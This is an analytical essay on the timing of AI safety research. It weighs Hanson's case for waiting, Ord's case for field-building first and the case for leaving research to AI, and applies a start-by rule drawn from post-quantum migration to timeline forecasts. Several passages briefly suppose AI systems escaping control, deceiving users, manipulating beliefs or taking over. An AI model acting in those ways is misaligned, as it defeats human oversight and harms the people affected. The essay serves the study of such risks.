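# Should AI Safety Research Wait? The Timing of Safety Work and the Speed at Which Research Fields Can Grow

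## What postponing safety research means, and when one would have to start

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) set out this simple account of the field in *What Is AI Safety?*, but argue that it fits badly with how many safety researchers talk about their own work. People who argue about the timing of the research mostly mean the part that studies how to keep control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, and how to make such systems pursue the aims their developers intended.

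Much of the danger from AI lies in the future, so researchers and funders have to decide how much to do about it now. Postponement is the strategy of holding back most AI safety research until the problem looks important or close, and then spending heavily on it. Direct research is work on the safety problem itself, such as an experiment on a model, a proof, or a method of testing. Field-building is work that increases the number, skill or funding of future researchers, such as running a fellowship or raising money. A person can want to postpone direct research and still want a lot of field-building now.

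### Three forms of postponement

The oldest form of postponement is to wait until problems become visible. Its best-known advocate is the economist Robin Hanson, who holds that later researchers will know more and have more to spend. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with a group that studies AI forecasts, he granted that AI will at some point deserve a fair bit of effort, but objected to making that effort long before there are concrete systems to study. He also thinks the time to build a field is "just before you want to use a field". This strategy works only if the problems become visible early enough.

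A different strategy is to grow the field now and leave most of the direct research until later. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2014 that early effort does more good when it changes the direction or size of later effort than when it goes into the problem itself. Following this advice means spending the early years recruiting, training and saving. The risk is that the field ends up with many members but little experience of the problem.

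The newest form of postponement leaves the research to AI systems. *Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on AI strategy (research into how society should handle the transition to advanced AI), applies this idea to a wide range of topics. The essay argues that AI help will at some point multiply the capacity for research, so strategy researchers should postpone questions about later stages of the transition, such as how to align superintelligent AI, unless they have a positive reason to think a question timely. It still supports safety work on the AI systems of the next few years, and it recommends a brief first look even at questions that can wait, partly as a hedge against having misjudged them. But AI systems good enough to do the research may already be dangerous, or may produce research that only looks good.

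### Why the same amount of work can be worth more or less

People in this dispute count effort in researcher-years. A researcher-year is one researcher working full time for one year, so four researcher-years can mean one researcher working for four years or two researchers working for two years.

In research, the exchange is rarely so simple. One reason is diminishing returns, which means that each added researcher or dollar produces less progress than the one before. Another is serial depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another, no matter how many researchers are available. Similarly, twenty bakers cannot make a loaf of bread much sooner than two, because the dough has to rise before it goes into the oven.

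Suppose a funder can pay for 200 researcher-years, either as 10 researchers for 20 years or as 100 researchers for two. The two-year programme loses more to diminishing returns, because 100 people start at once on the same few promising ideas. Economists measure this loss with a returns exponent, the power to which one raises the number of researchers to get their yearly output. The two-year programme may also fail completely, because if the solution needs a chain of steps that takes four years, adding researchers will not complete it in two.

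But the slow programme's first researchers choose their topics without knowing what the dangerous systems will look like. Ord calls this nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a problem is, the less we know about its form and the best ways to work on it. Some of their 200 researcher-years will go into designs that nobody ever builds. The hundred who start late can study the actual systems, and they may have better tools. The essay on postponing strategy questions argues that once AI tools multiply research capacity, a piece of work added today could turn out to be worth orders of magnitude less, unless its results are useful before then or make the AI help arrive sooner.

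In *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo, Leo and Gertler note that only people working now can deal with a risk that comes soon, whereas people in the future can deal with one that comes later. But they also note that later risks may be larger, and that capacity built today may increase the total effort against them. They expect the best plan to mix work aimed at different time horizons. That seems right, but it leaves open how large each share should be, and most of the dispute is about that.

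### The start-by rule

However one weighs those considerations, a late start runs into a limit. Let the arrival date be the year in which AI becomes capable enough to cause the harm that the research should prevent. Before that date someone has to build a field, the field has to work through the steps that come in sequence, and AI developers or governments have to adopt the results. So:

latest safe start = arrival date − (years to build the field + years of research in sequence + years to get results adopted)

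If building the field takes three years, the research four and adoption one, the lead time is eight years. If AI of the relevant kind arrives in 2040, work has to begin by 2032. A programme that begins in 2035 delivers in 2043, three years late. Extra money in 2035 helps only to the extent that it shortens one of the three stages. It can perhaps speed up hiring, but it does little to shorten the four years of research, because those steps have to be done in sequence.

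These numbers are illustrative, and simply adding them up leaves out some complications. The stages can overlap, which shortens the lead time, because a few experienced people can start the research while recruits are still in training. Failed research directions lengthen it. If one fails after two years, an eight-year lead time becomes ten. The calculation also gives the latest safe starting date, and the best date may be much earlier.

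Hanson accepts a similar condition. In the AI Impacts interview he asked for an argument that the time it takes to build a field roughly matches the time until anyone needs it. He and his critics disagree about the size of the numbers. Under the rule, anyone who waits for visible problems has to assume that a warning sign (an event or result that makes the danger visible to people who did not already accept it) will come at least eight years before arrival. Building the field now removes three of those years and leaves five. Handing the work to AI could shorten both the field-building and the research, in the best case to very little, but somebody still has to check the results and put them into practice, and the helpful AI has to come before the dangerous kind.

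Nobody knows when AI of a given capability will arrive. Estimates of the date, called AI timelines, differ by decades, and a single forecaster usually gives a range of dates. The table applies the eight-year lead time to an invented forecast.

| Chance that AI has arrived | By the year | Latest safe start |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2024 |
| 25% | 2036 | 2028 |
| 50% | 2044 | 2036 |
| 75% | 2060 | 2052 |

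A planner who takes the middle estimate and starts in 2036 accepts an even chance of being late. To cut that chance to one in four, she has to start in 2028. To cut it to one in ten, she should have started in 2024, two decades before her own best guess for when AI will arrive. The lead time is also a guess. If the research needs eight years of sequential work instead of four, every date in the last column moves four years earlier.

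How a forecast spreads probability across years can matter as much as its average. Two forecasters might both expect AI in 40 years on average. One is confident to within five years either way, so she would consider it safe to start 27 years from now, eight years before her earliest date. The other gives AI the same 1 in 40 chance of arriving each year, which implies an 18% chance that it arrives within the next eight years, so even a start today may be too late. Hanson and his main opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed over something close to this.

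Forecasts can be too uncertain for the rule to give a useful start date. *Which questions can't we punt?* offers what it calls an eyeballed guess that capacity for strategic research will be 100 times today's in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. The forecast date serves as a deadline for whatever people must finish without the added capacity. If that work has an eight-year lead time, it could start seven years from now at the long end of the range, but by the central guess it should have started three years ago.

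### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have used a rule of this form for years. A large enough quantum computer would break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic, and Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations need to move to quantum-safe methods before such a machine exists, and sooner still where data has to stay secret for a long time. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) gives the inequality that bears Mosca's name. Let X be the number of years for which data must remain confidential, Y the years that migration takes, and Z the years until the quantum computer arrives. An organisation has to act when

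X + Y > Z

X matters because an adversary can record encrypted data today and decrypt it later. If a hospital's records must stay private for ten years, its migration takes five, and the machine is 12 years away, the hospital is already three years late, because 10 + 5 > 12. The latest safe start date is the machine's arrival date minus (X + Y), which is the start-by rule with different terms in the bracket.

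As with AI, the uncertain quantity is Z. For *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts, who put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within 15. By those figures, the hospital would more likely than not expose some records even if it began at once. *GAUGE* (2026), a mathematical framework for measuring cryptographic security, treats the choice as a stopping problem, in which one keeps revising the probability of arrival and migrates when it crosses a threshold. If the arrival date is certain, the threshold reduces to Mosca's inequality. If it is uncertain, anyone who publishes a deadline accepts some chance of being late, whether or not they state it. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that Baradziej compared four families of timing model and traced their conflicting recommendations to how they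 represent arrival, which discount rate they use, and whether they count the interception of data as a harm already under way.

*Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports estimates of Z that range from 2030 to more than 30 years away, but says experts agree on preparing now. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) modelled the migration of the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum and found that a start in 2026 would finish around 2029–2031, well before a quantum computer arrives even on an optimistic estimate of 2035. In the scenarios it tested, assets were at risk only if the start was delayed to around 2033 and the quantum computer arrived early.

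The comparison makes AI safety look further along than it is, because Mosca's Y covers only the time needed to move to an existing solution. Cryptographers have had quantum-safe standards since 2024, but the research behind them took far longer than the migration should. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer interviewed in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), dates the work on quantum-resistant algorithms to the early 2000s. AI safety researchers still have most of the equivalent research ahead of them, and they cannot say how long it will take.

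An agreed timetable can shift, as events at the end of 2026 showed. A US executive order in June had set migration deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. On 2 December the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had made discoveries that affected some cryptography in use but posed no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately urged operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their migration. Days before the announcement, the AI company Anthropic had published theoretical results that "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", the mathematics on which several of the quantum-safe replacements rest, though it saw no practical consequences for today's systems. A planner could take these events as a reason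 to start early, because the threat may arrive sooner than expected and by a route nobody had forecast, but also as a reason to wait, because work done in advance may rest on assumptions that later findings weaken.

### The dispute from 2008 to 2026

- 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, on the blog they share, whether AI will arrive too suddenly for a late start.
- 2014: Ord publishes *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*.
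- 2015: Owen Cotton-Barratt, also at Oxford, offers simple quantitative models for dividing effort between near and distant risks.
- 2017: Yudkowsky argues that no event will serve as a fire alarm for advanced AI.
- 2019: Hanson tells AI Impacts that it is still the wrong time for a large effort.
- 2022: OpenAI announces a plan to train AI systems to do alignment research.
- By 2026: *Which questions can't we punt?* extends the case for leaving work to AI from technical safety to AI strategy as a whole.

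## The case for waiting until the problems are visible

Hanson starts from the observation that, with most large problems, people wait until the problem shows up in some substantial form before working on it. Nobody needed to study car crashes before there were cars, and each crash is small enough to learn from. In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson granted that early action helps with some problems, but he thinks anyone who says AI is one of them has to show why. He made the same demand in his June 2022 essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*

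He still wants some people to work on the subject in the meantime. He expects nearly all the effort to go eventually into fixing actual problems as they appear. Thinking in general terms about what might go wrong is a separate and much smaller job, and he thinks 100 people, or perhaps ten, are enough for it. He also thinks somebody has to keep asking whether it is time to start the larger effort. He had no objection to work on problems that already existed in 2019, such as hacking and deepfakes.

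### Control depends on knowing the design

In the interview Hanson imagined people in the year 1000 trying to solve today's problems, such as nuclear war, social media addiction and police invasions of privacy. They could not have done anything useful, and a field of nuclear-war studies founded then would have had nothing to study for more than nine centuries. He concluded that people should build a field only shortly before they need it. In *AI Risk Again*, written in March 2023 after ChatGPT had alarmed many people, he made the same point about people in 1500 and the weapons and organisations of the 20th century.

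These examples are persuasive mostly because the gap is so long. A physicist who worried about atomic bombs in 1935 would have been ten years early, and it might take about that long to build a field and do some research. So the examples show that people can start absurdly early, but they don't show that anyone working on AI safety in 2019 had started too early.

Hanson has a better argument, which does not depend on the gap. Engineers who design a nuclear plant try to anticipate failures, most of which never happen. They ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst or strut broke, then consider failures in pairs, and change the design where the results look bad. But they can do this only because they have a specific design. A description such as "a machine that gets energy from atoms" would give them nothing to check. Hanson thinks most early work on AI safety has this problem, because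 it starts from an abstract description of a very capable system.

He also expects the first failures to be survivable. In the 2022 essay he considers an AI that schedules cars for a taxi firm. If it stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole company or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But he argues that people already live with the risk that managers or generals will seize control, and that competitors, rival armies and liability insurance limit the harm to everyone else. If the harm from AI is limited in the same way, society can learn from its mistakes. The comparison with car crashes fails, however, if a single AI failure could be large enough to leave no chance of learning from it.

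### What saved money buys

Spending on safety research now also has an opportunity cost. In the 2022 essay Hanson points out that money invested today will pay for far more analysis later. Suppose a funder has $10 million and can earn 5% a year after inflation. After 20 years the fund is worth

$10 million × 1.05^20 = $26.5 million

or about 2.65 times as much. A dollar of research today therefore has to do at least 2.65 times as much good as a dollar of research in 20 years, or the funder should wait. If Hanson is right that early researchers mostly study the wrong designs, today's dollar is worth less than the later one, and the case for waiting is stronger still.

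The figure of 2.65 is too high if the funder wants to buy researchers' time, because researchers' pay tends to rise faster than prices. If pay rises by 1.5% a year above inflation, the same researcher costs 1.35 times as much after 20 years, and the fund buys only about twice as many researcher-years. The gain is also small if the wait is short, since 5% interest adds only about 10% to the fund over two years.

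### The slacking calculation

Some research tools improve faster than money grows. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked out when an astronomer should start a long computation. The paper is partly a joke, but the mathematics is sound. They assume that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, and that the astronomer can afford one computer.

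Let N be the number of months the computation would take on a machine bought today. If she waits s months before buying, her machine will be 2^(s/18) times as fast, so she will finish after

T = s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

The first term is the wait and the second is the computation. Each further month of waiting adds one month to the first term and shortens the second by

N × (ln 2 / 18) × 2^(−s/18) months

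where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. Waiting pays as long as this saving is more than one month. At the start, when s = 0, the saving is N × ln 2 / 18, which is more than one month only if N is greater than 18 / ln 2, or about 26. So a computation that takes less than 26 months on today's machine finishes soonest if she starts at once. For a longer one she should wait until the saving has fallen to exactly one month, which happens when

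s = 26 × ln(N / 26)

At that point the computation takes 26 months on the machine she can then buy, however long it would have taken at the outset.

| Time needed on today's machine | Best wait | Total time until the result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | none | 20 months |
| 41 months | 12 months | 38 months |
| 120 months | 40 months | 66 months |
| 240 months | 58 months | 84 months |

If a computation would take ten years, an astronomer who waits more than three years to start it gets her result four and a half years before a colleague who started at once. If safety research resembled this computation, Hanson's advice would be right even for people who want the answer as early as possible.

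The calculation works because chip makers build faster computers whether or not the astronomer is working. Safety researchers also get some of their tools without having to build them, since AI companies keep producing more capable models to study and use. But other tools, such as methods for testing whether a model is deceiving its users, come mostly from safety researchers themselves, so few would be developed if those researchers all waited for better methods.

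The astronomer also needs nothing before the computation ends. In the ten-year case, if she waits, she has nothing to show after 40 months, while a colleague who started at once has finished a third of the work. She does not overtake him until month 51. Being behind until then does not matter if a partial computation is useless, but a third of a safety programme may already help with the AI systems in use, or show that the rest should go in a different direction.

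The date must also be known or not matter. If somebody might need whatever is ready at month 40, the best wait is shorter than the formula gives, and may be zero. Hanson's argument about savings depends on the same conditions. The money grows by itself, but the funder must need nothing in the meantime and must know roughly when to stop saving.

### Why Hanson expects enough warning

Hanson responds to the problem of the unknown date by arguing that AI will not arrive suddenly. He and Yudkowsky debated a scenario they call "foom", in which one project finds a decisive insight and its AI quickly grows from insignificance to more power than the rest of the world. Hanson agrees that people would have to prepare for this scenario in advance, but he thinks it is very unlikely.

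He puts the question in terms of lumpiness, meaning how much of progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. If human-level AI depends on one big discovery that could come at any time, then even an average wait of 200 years means a 1 in 200 chance that it comes next year, which is enough to justify some work now. If it depends on thousands of small improvements, the total time may vary by only about 10%, and people can safely start late.

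Hanson looks to other innovations for evidence. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly after about 1800, and the largest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. Citations of research papers are distributed in much the same way in every academic field, and the most cited papers receive only a small share of the total. Hanson admits that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, looked like a jump, but he recalls an analysis in which it was on trend after adjusting for the computing power its makers used. In the 2022 essay he adds that jumps in narrow technologies average out over broad ones, and that "mental tasks" is a broader category than energy or transport.

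*Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, a reply from November 2019, accepts the citation statistics but denies that they tell us much about how much warning we will get. Mathematics has the same distribution of citations as other fields, but its breakthroughs can still come with little warning. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Poincaré conjecture for about a century when Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. He had built on ideas from the 1980s, so in hindsight the progress was gradual, but until he finished nobody knew whether those ideas were on the right track. The objection seems right to me. Independent measures of progress can be smooth while the last step still surprises everyone, and a planner choosing a starting date needs to know how many steps remain.

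### Whether early alarm wastes credibility

Hanson thinks early warnings can do harm as well as waste money. He compares AI risk to space colonisation, whose enthusiasts have said for 50 years that its time has come. People have learned to ignore them, and may still ignore them when they are finally right. *AI Risk Again* reports a burst of anxiety about automation roughly every three decades since the 1930s. Each time, impressive demonstrations wrongly persuaded many people that machines would soon do all human work.

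The damage depends on what people say and how many of them say it. An engineer who says a pipe will break soon loses her reputation if it holds, but one who says only that it could break does not. Hanson thinks a hundred cautious experts could limit themselves to saying what could go wrong, as computer security experts mostly do. But AI risk also has what he calls 100,000 fans, and the experts cannot control what those fans say. He also complains that few people think seriously about the long-term future, and he would like most of them to study other scenarios.

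The 2019 reply says that most writing on AI safety avoids giving dates and defends the work as worthwhile whenever AI arrives. It also concedes that many people in the field privately expected advanced AI within ten or 20 years. Private views tend to leak out, so Hanson's worry is more reasonable than the official caution suggests. But his argument is against loud predictions. Funding research without a public campaign would not damage credibility if the danger turned out to be distant. His argument also assumes that the alarm will prove false, or at least decades early, so it depends on his forecast.

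### Wei Dai's other reasons for urgency

In 2017 Hanson wrote that, as far as he could tell, foom was still the main reason for society to worry about AI risk so early. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, drafted a reply that August and published it in 2019. It gave several other reasons, any one of which would be enough.

- Human property rights may not survive a large gap in ability between people and AI systems, even if the gap opens across the whole world at once and no single project takes over.
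- Making an AI share its owners' values probably adds to the cost of designing and running it. If developers deploy the first human-level systems without this, the safer systems may never catch up in the market.
- AI systems may take over the economy at a pace that is slow for them but quick for us, which would leave little time to correct their values.
- Much more capable systems may follow soon after human-level ones, and may be good enough at persuasion to change what people believe and want. People would then need an equally capable AI on their side to protect them.

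None of these requires a sudden jump by one project. The second is a particular problem for Hanson's argument, because he relies on competition to keep AI systems in check, and in this case competition would favour the less safe product.

Hanson replied that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources spent on it, and much less on time. He granted that some problems take a certain amount of time whatever the resources, but he saw no sign that AI safety was one of them. He thought 10,000 researchers working for a year could do about as much as 100 working for a century, and the larger group, starting later, would have real systems to study. Waiting would still be possible even if change was fast, as long as the warning came early enough and money could move quickly.

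Others in the discussion doubted this. One compared the task to discovering general relativity, where 50 mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and 50 Einsteins would not have been 50 times as fast. Another pointed out that many small teams can usefully work in parallel if the solution is a single breakthrough that any of them might make. So the answer depends on what kind of problem AI safety is, and Hanson gave little evidence for his view. Wei Dai thought that the safest approaches require answering hard philosophical questions, which might take a century, so a clear ten-year warning would come far too late. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and expected to learn more from variations on actual systems.

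Wei Dai's most useful objection is that researchers cannot save their time for later the way funders can save money. A researcher who stays out of AI safety this year cannot do two years of work next year, and her absence does not give the field an additional researcher in the future. Saved money may also add little, even if the fund has grown 2.65 times, because once the danger is obvious many other people will offer money too, while qualified researchers will be as hard to find as before.

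Hanson answered that the label makes no difference, because if neither money nor talent can be moved, there is nothing to decide. That is true, but they can be moved in different ways. A researcher who will not be needed for decades can do other useful work, and a funder can support another cause, but neither of these saves resources for a later effort on AI safety. Hanson's point about opportunity cost still holds, but his argument from compound interest mostly fails unless somebody makes sure that there will be researchers to hire.

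Another argument from the discussion accepts Hanson's reasoning about gradual progress but uses it to support early work. Suppose foom and gradual progress are equally likely, and that gradual progress will bring enough warning to raise funding tenfold. Then the gradual future will be well funded anyway, and today's money does more good preparing for foom, because no later donors will fund that work. Hanson would reject the even odds, but the argument still has some force at lower ones. A small chance of foom can therefore justify more early work than its probability suggests.

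### When a visible problem is still unsolved

Hanson's strategy assumes that once people see a problem, they can solve it in time. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview* describes how this might fail even if AI improves slowly over 10 or 20 years. Each year, a system that has escaped control causes a worse accident. Everyone can see the failure and even reproduce it, but the proposed fixes either do not work or make the AI less useful. Some countries regulate, while in others developers hope that a more capable model will understand people better and so be safer. If advanced AI takes N years and the safety research takes N + 5, the research will finish too late unless the warnings speed it up or slow down the AI.

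The same reply argues that some choices can only be made early. Today's research influences which kind of AI people will build, and some kinds may be much harder to control than others. If somebody finds a good argument against an approach that is still decades from success, researchers can switch to another fairly easily. Once working code is on the internet, it will be very hard to stop people everywhere from running it. This is the early leverage that Hanson asked for. But it helps only if people can tell in advance which approaches are dangerous, and Hanson doubts they can without a concrete design.

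### Hanson's forecast and Hanson's rule

In 2019 Hanson expected human-level AI to be at least a century away, and perhaps several. He had asked experienced researchers how far their own specialities had come in the past 20 years, and projected that pace forward. He trusted these answers more than researchers' direct forecasts, which were often 40 or 50 years, because people tend to overlook obstacles when they think abstractly about a distant subject. He also said that past experience would be a poor guide if the field's methods or incentives changed.

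Hanson's view has changed little since. In *AI Risk Again* he expected a transition in the next few centuries, most likely caused by AI. It would last about a decade, and afterwards the world economy would double every few months instead of every 15 years. He thought a decade was plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal control problems. He also thought it was an odd time for alarm, because chatbots were not agents with plans and hidden intentions of their own. In 2024 he debated the host of the podcast Doom Debates. According to the host's account, *Robin Hanson AI X Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Hanson still thought that human-level AI could take 100 years and still wanted to wait until the systems were further along.

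Recent evidence counts against Hanson's forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts made over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd lists agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model act on a task over many steps, among the sources of progress that have kept working, which also weakens Hanson's 2023 reason for calm. Eighteen months cannot refute a forecast of a century, but they included the kind of change in methods that Hanson said would make his projection unreliable.

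Other forecasters' estimates are now far from his. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduces a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil, the more cautious of the two, gives about a 20% chance that AI systems will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher once known for expecting gradual progress, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

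One can accept Hanson's rule about when to build a field without accepting his forecast. Near the end of the 2019 interview, Asya Bergal asked him about safety work that assumes human-level AI will arrive within about 20 years and be built with methods like those already in use. Hanson said that he had no objection to such work on that assumption, and that the case for it grows with the probability one gives the assumption, but he disputed how probable the assumption was.

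The next table applies the start-by rule to the forecasts, again with a lead time of eight years. The forecasts are for different events, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

| Forecast | Date used | Latest safe start |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson in 2019: human-level AI in a century at the earliest | 2119 | 2111 |
| Erdil: median for full automation | 2040 | 2032 |
| Kokotajlo: better than even odds that AI surpasses every expert before 2029 | end of 2028 | end of 2020 |
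| Christiano: possible takeover within a year | late 2027 | late 2019 |

If Christiano is right, the last safe time to start was around the month AI Impacts published the interview. Even Erdil's view does not support waiting until 2032, because he gives a 20% chance that AI will arrive before 2029. Anyone unwilling to accept that much risk would also have had to start by the end of 2020. Under this rule, any error in the forecast shifts the starting date by the same amount, so a person who expects AI 80 years too late also starts 80 years too late.

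Hanson did suggest a safeguard against this, which is to track progress so that people know when to begin. One measure he favours is a US government dataset that rates how automated about 800 kinds of job are. In 20 years of this data, he found little change in which jobs were automated, and almost no effect on wages or the number of workers. He acknowledged that such data track the actual effects of automation, not the chance of something extreme. They would be a good trigger only if AI took over many jobs at least eight years before it became dangerous. His opponent in the 2024 debate thought that by then it would be too late, and preferred to watch how many tasks AI can do and how well.

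If timelines are short, most of the reasons for waiting are weak. A funder who saves for one more year gains 5%. Researchers can study systems that may be similar in design to the dangerous ones, instead of guessing at the design from an abstract description. By Hanson's own standard, that is when direct research becomes worthwhile. But a programme that needs eight years cannot finish in one, whatever its budget. This is partly why Christiano now calls for a pause in AI development until alignment and security are in a much better state.

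## The case for building up people and resources first

Ord agrees with Hanson that much of the direct research people do decades ahead will be wasted, but he does not conclude that they should save their money and wait. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), he argues that they should spend the early years on the kinds of work that are worth more the earlier people do them. The essay covers existential risks in general, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, with AI as the main example.

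### Five effects of timing

Nearsightedness, the difficulty of telling far in advance which work will be useful, is the effect that favours late work. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that AI was not the largest risk, or that she had studied the wrong part of it. Mainstream AI researchers might have solved her problem anyway, or regulation might have mattered more. None of this would be her fault, but she would have achieved more by waiting until the problem was clearer.

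Ord describes four other effects that favour early work. One is course setting, which means working out what a group should be doing and changing direction if necessary. A movement might be training specialists to fight one particular risk when it needs people who could work on several, and it will waste less if it finds this out early. Another is self-improvement, a lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep. A person who takes a degree at 20 can use it for longer than one who takes it at 50. Organisations can also improve themselves, for instance by becoming less likely to collapse.

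Growth is work that increases the amount of labour available later. Ord expects money in the stock market to buy about twice as much labour after two or three decades, but recruiting can increase labour far more because recruits bring in further recruits. He thinks an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. For the extra labour to multiply a hundredfold in 30 years, it would have to grow by about 17% every year, but Ord expects growth to level off once a movement has reached the people most likely to join. After that, most of the members gained through early recruiting are people who would have joined by then anyway.

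Ord was least certain about serial depth. It is a reason to begin some of the deeper research early, but the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most. He could not say how much of a head start research needs, or whether the benefit of starting early outweighs the risk of working on the wrong problem.

Ord's conclusion depends on money, political influence and a large body of supporters being more flexible than a specific research project. They can be put toward whatever turns out to matter, so nearsightedness affects them much less. He therefore expects the best career advice to change over the decades, from movement building and course setting, to gathering flexible resources, to specialist technical work.

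### What the factors of ten imply

In 2014, Ord thought it quite plausible that direct research done then had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or course setting had ten times as much. If both comparisons are with later research, an hour of recruiting in 2014 would have been worth more than 100 hours of direct research that year. He did not base these numbers on data or a model, and he asked others to build quantitative models.

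A loss of nine-tenths is easier to reach than it may seem. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is the right risk to work on, an even chance that the researcher has picked the right approach, an even chance that nobody else would have done the work, and an even chance that later tools would not have made it easy. If these are independent, the chance that the work keeps its value is

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16

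or about 6%. But someone who has already settled on AI safety can leave out the first of these, which doubles the figure to 1/8. The odds are invented, but on this reasoning nearsightedness should cost AI safety research less than Ord's figure for existential risk in general.

Both factors should also shrink as the deadline gets closer. Ord had 25 to 35 years in mind. The table counts an hour of direct research at the deadline as 1 and assumes that each factor grows at a steady rate and reaches ten after 30 years.

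| Years to the deadline | An hour of growth work now | An hour of direct research now | Advantage of growth work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0.10 | 100 times |
| 20 | 4.6 | 0.22 | 22 times |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.46 | 4.6 times |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.68 | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.86 | 1.4 times |

Growth work still has a large advantage with ten years left. With two years left the advantage is small, and it disappears if recruits need most of that time for training. Assuming that nearsightedness declines at a steady rate is a simplification, because it may decline quite suddenly when researchers first see the kind of system they will have to control.

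### When Ord would do research early

Ord allows several exceptions. People may need some early research to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts deserve attention. Early research may also give a new field enough academic credibility to attract mainstream scientists, who would do far more work than the pioneers could. And it helps with fundraising and recruiting, since a movement that stays abstract for a long time is very hard to keep together. In each case he values the research for its effect on later work. He later added a note accepting a further reason from Cotton-Barratt, that direct research is a hedge in case the risk arrives early.

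These exceptions could cover a lot of research, and Ord does not say how much. In July 2014, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* argued that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do it, while people who only talk about research attract others who like to talk. The commenter added that trying things out teaches lessons that planning cannot, and that a movement that saves its effort for later may have disbanded by then. On this view, a field needs a steady supply of real research to grow at all.

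### How the forecasts have moved

Ord based his dates on a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where he worked. Their median estimate of the year by which there would be an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among the "Top 100" AI researchers in the survey, it was 2050.

Ord's own median is now 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, as he defines it in *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026. The date is close to the one he used in 2014, so the time remaining has fallen by more than half. He is also very uncertain, with an 80% range of three to 100 years and about a 1 in 5 chance that such AI arrives within five years. In July he still thought it was likely a decade away, according to the summary of an interview, *Toby Ord on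 where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026).

Other forecasters have changed their minds much more. Ord reproduces a chart in which the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. By this they mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They revised their forecasts after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate.

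Some experts still give much later dates. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that a panel of experts and superforecasters gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. But the panel answered in April and May, before METR's estimate, and Todd's comparison found that superforecasters were among the groups that most underestimated recent progress.

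Ord also wanted more emphasis on growth, self-improvement and course setting in the decade to 2024, and more on direct research in the decades after that, so by his own schedule the balance should already be shifting towards direct research. The illustrative start-by rule allowed four years for research and one for adoption, so work could start in 2033 for arrival in 2038. But being ready for Ord's 1 in 5 chance of arrival by 2031 would mean starting in 2026.

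Ord still thinks people who work on AI risk undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. For example, a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value if the chance of transformative AI in that time is 1 in 5. But he now also argues for doing direct work soon, because AI safety is probably more neglected today than it will be later, so each contribution counts for more. Sometimes this matters more than the chance of being too late.

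### How early safety work has aged

Some safety research from before 2018 is now old enough that we can use it to test the nearsightedness claim. The best-known success is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate an AI system's behaviour and developers train the system to behave in ways that people rate highly.

Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. In his 2023 retrospective, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalls that most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. In 2017 he joined OpenAI, where the first project was surprisingly successful. A prototype using that year's language models was not promising enough to expand. He hoped to complete a language-model version in the first half of 2018, but the team didn't finish its first one until 2019. OpenAI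 later used RLHF in ChatGPT, and the method became standard in the industry.

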